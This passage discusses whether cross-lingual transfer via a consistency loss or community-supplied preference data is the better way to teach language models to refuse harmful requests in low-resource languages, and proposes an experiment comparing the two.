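Those who favour transfer point out that speakers of most languages would wait years for a community process. Miao and colleagues argue that methods that need many good answers in every language are too expensive to extend widely. Bu and colleagues' consistency loss needs only translated requests, so a developer could apply it to dozens of languages in one training run. A Kurdish speaker would now get a model that refuses dangerous requests, and local reviewers could improve it later.

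Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests in Twi, Hausa and Amharic barely connect to the internal signals behind English refusals. But the models they measured had not been trained to build this connection, as the consistency loss does. The finding is a good reason not to rely on English-only training, but it is only weak evidence against cheap multilingual methods.

Transfer can only spread judgments that somebody has already made, so a developer can't use it to find out which Kurdish insults are missing from the English data. Experts spend the 800 hours supplying that information.

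The two camps therefore disagree mainly about preference data, which Banerjee and colleagues want community members to supply and supporters of transfer would take from English pairs. To test this directly, native speakers could spend 300 hours comparing answers for one copy of a model and 300 hours writing new harm prompts for another, which would get its comparisons from English pairs. A separate panel from the same community would then grade both copies. If the second copy did as well on everyday questions and better on local harms, developers should spend scarce native-speaker time on finding harms.
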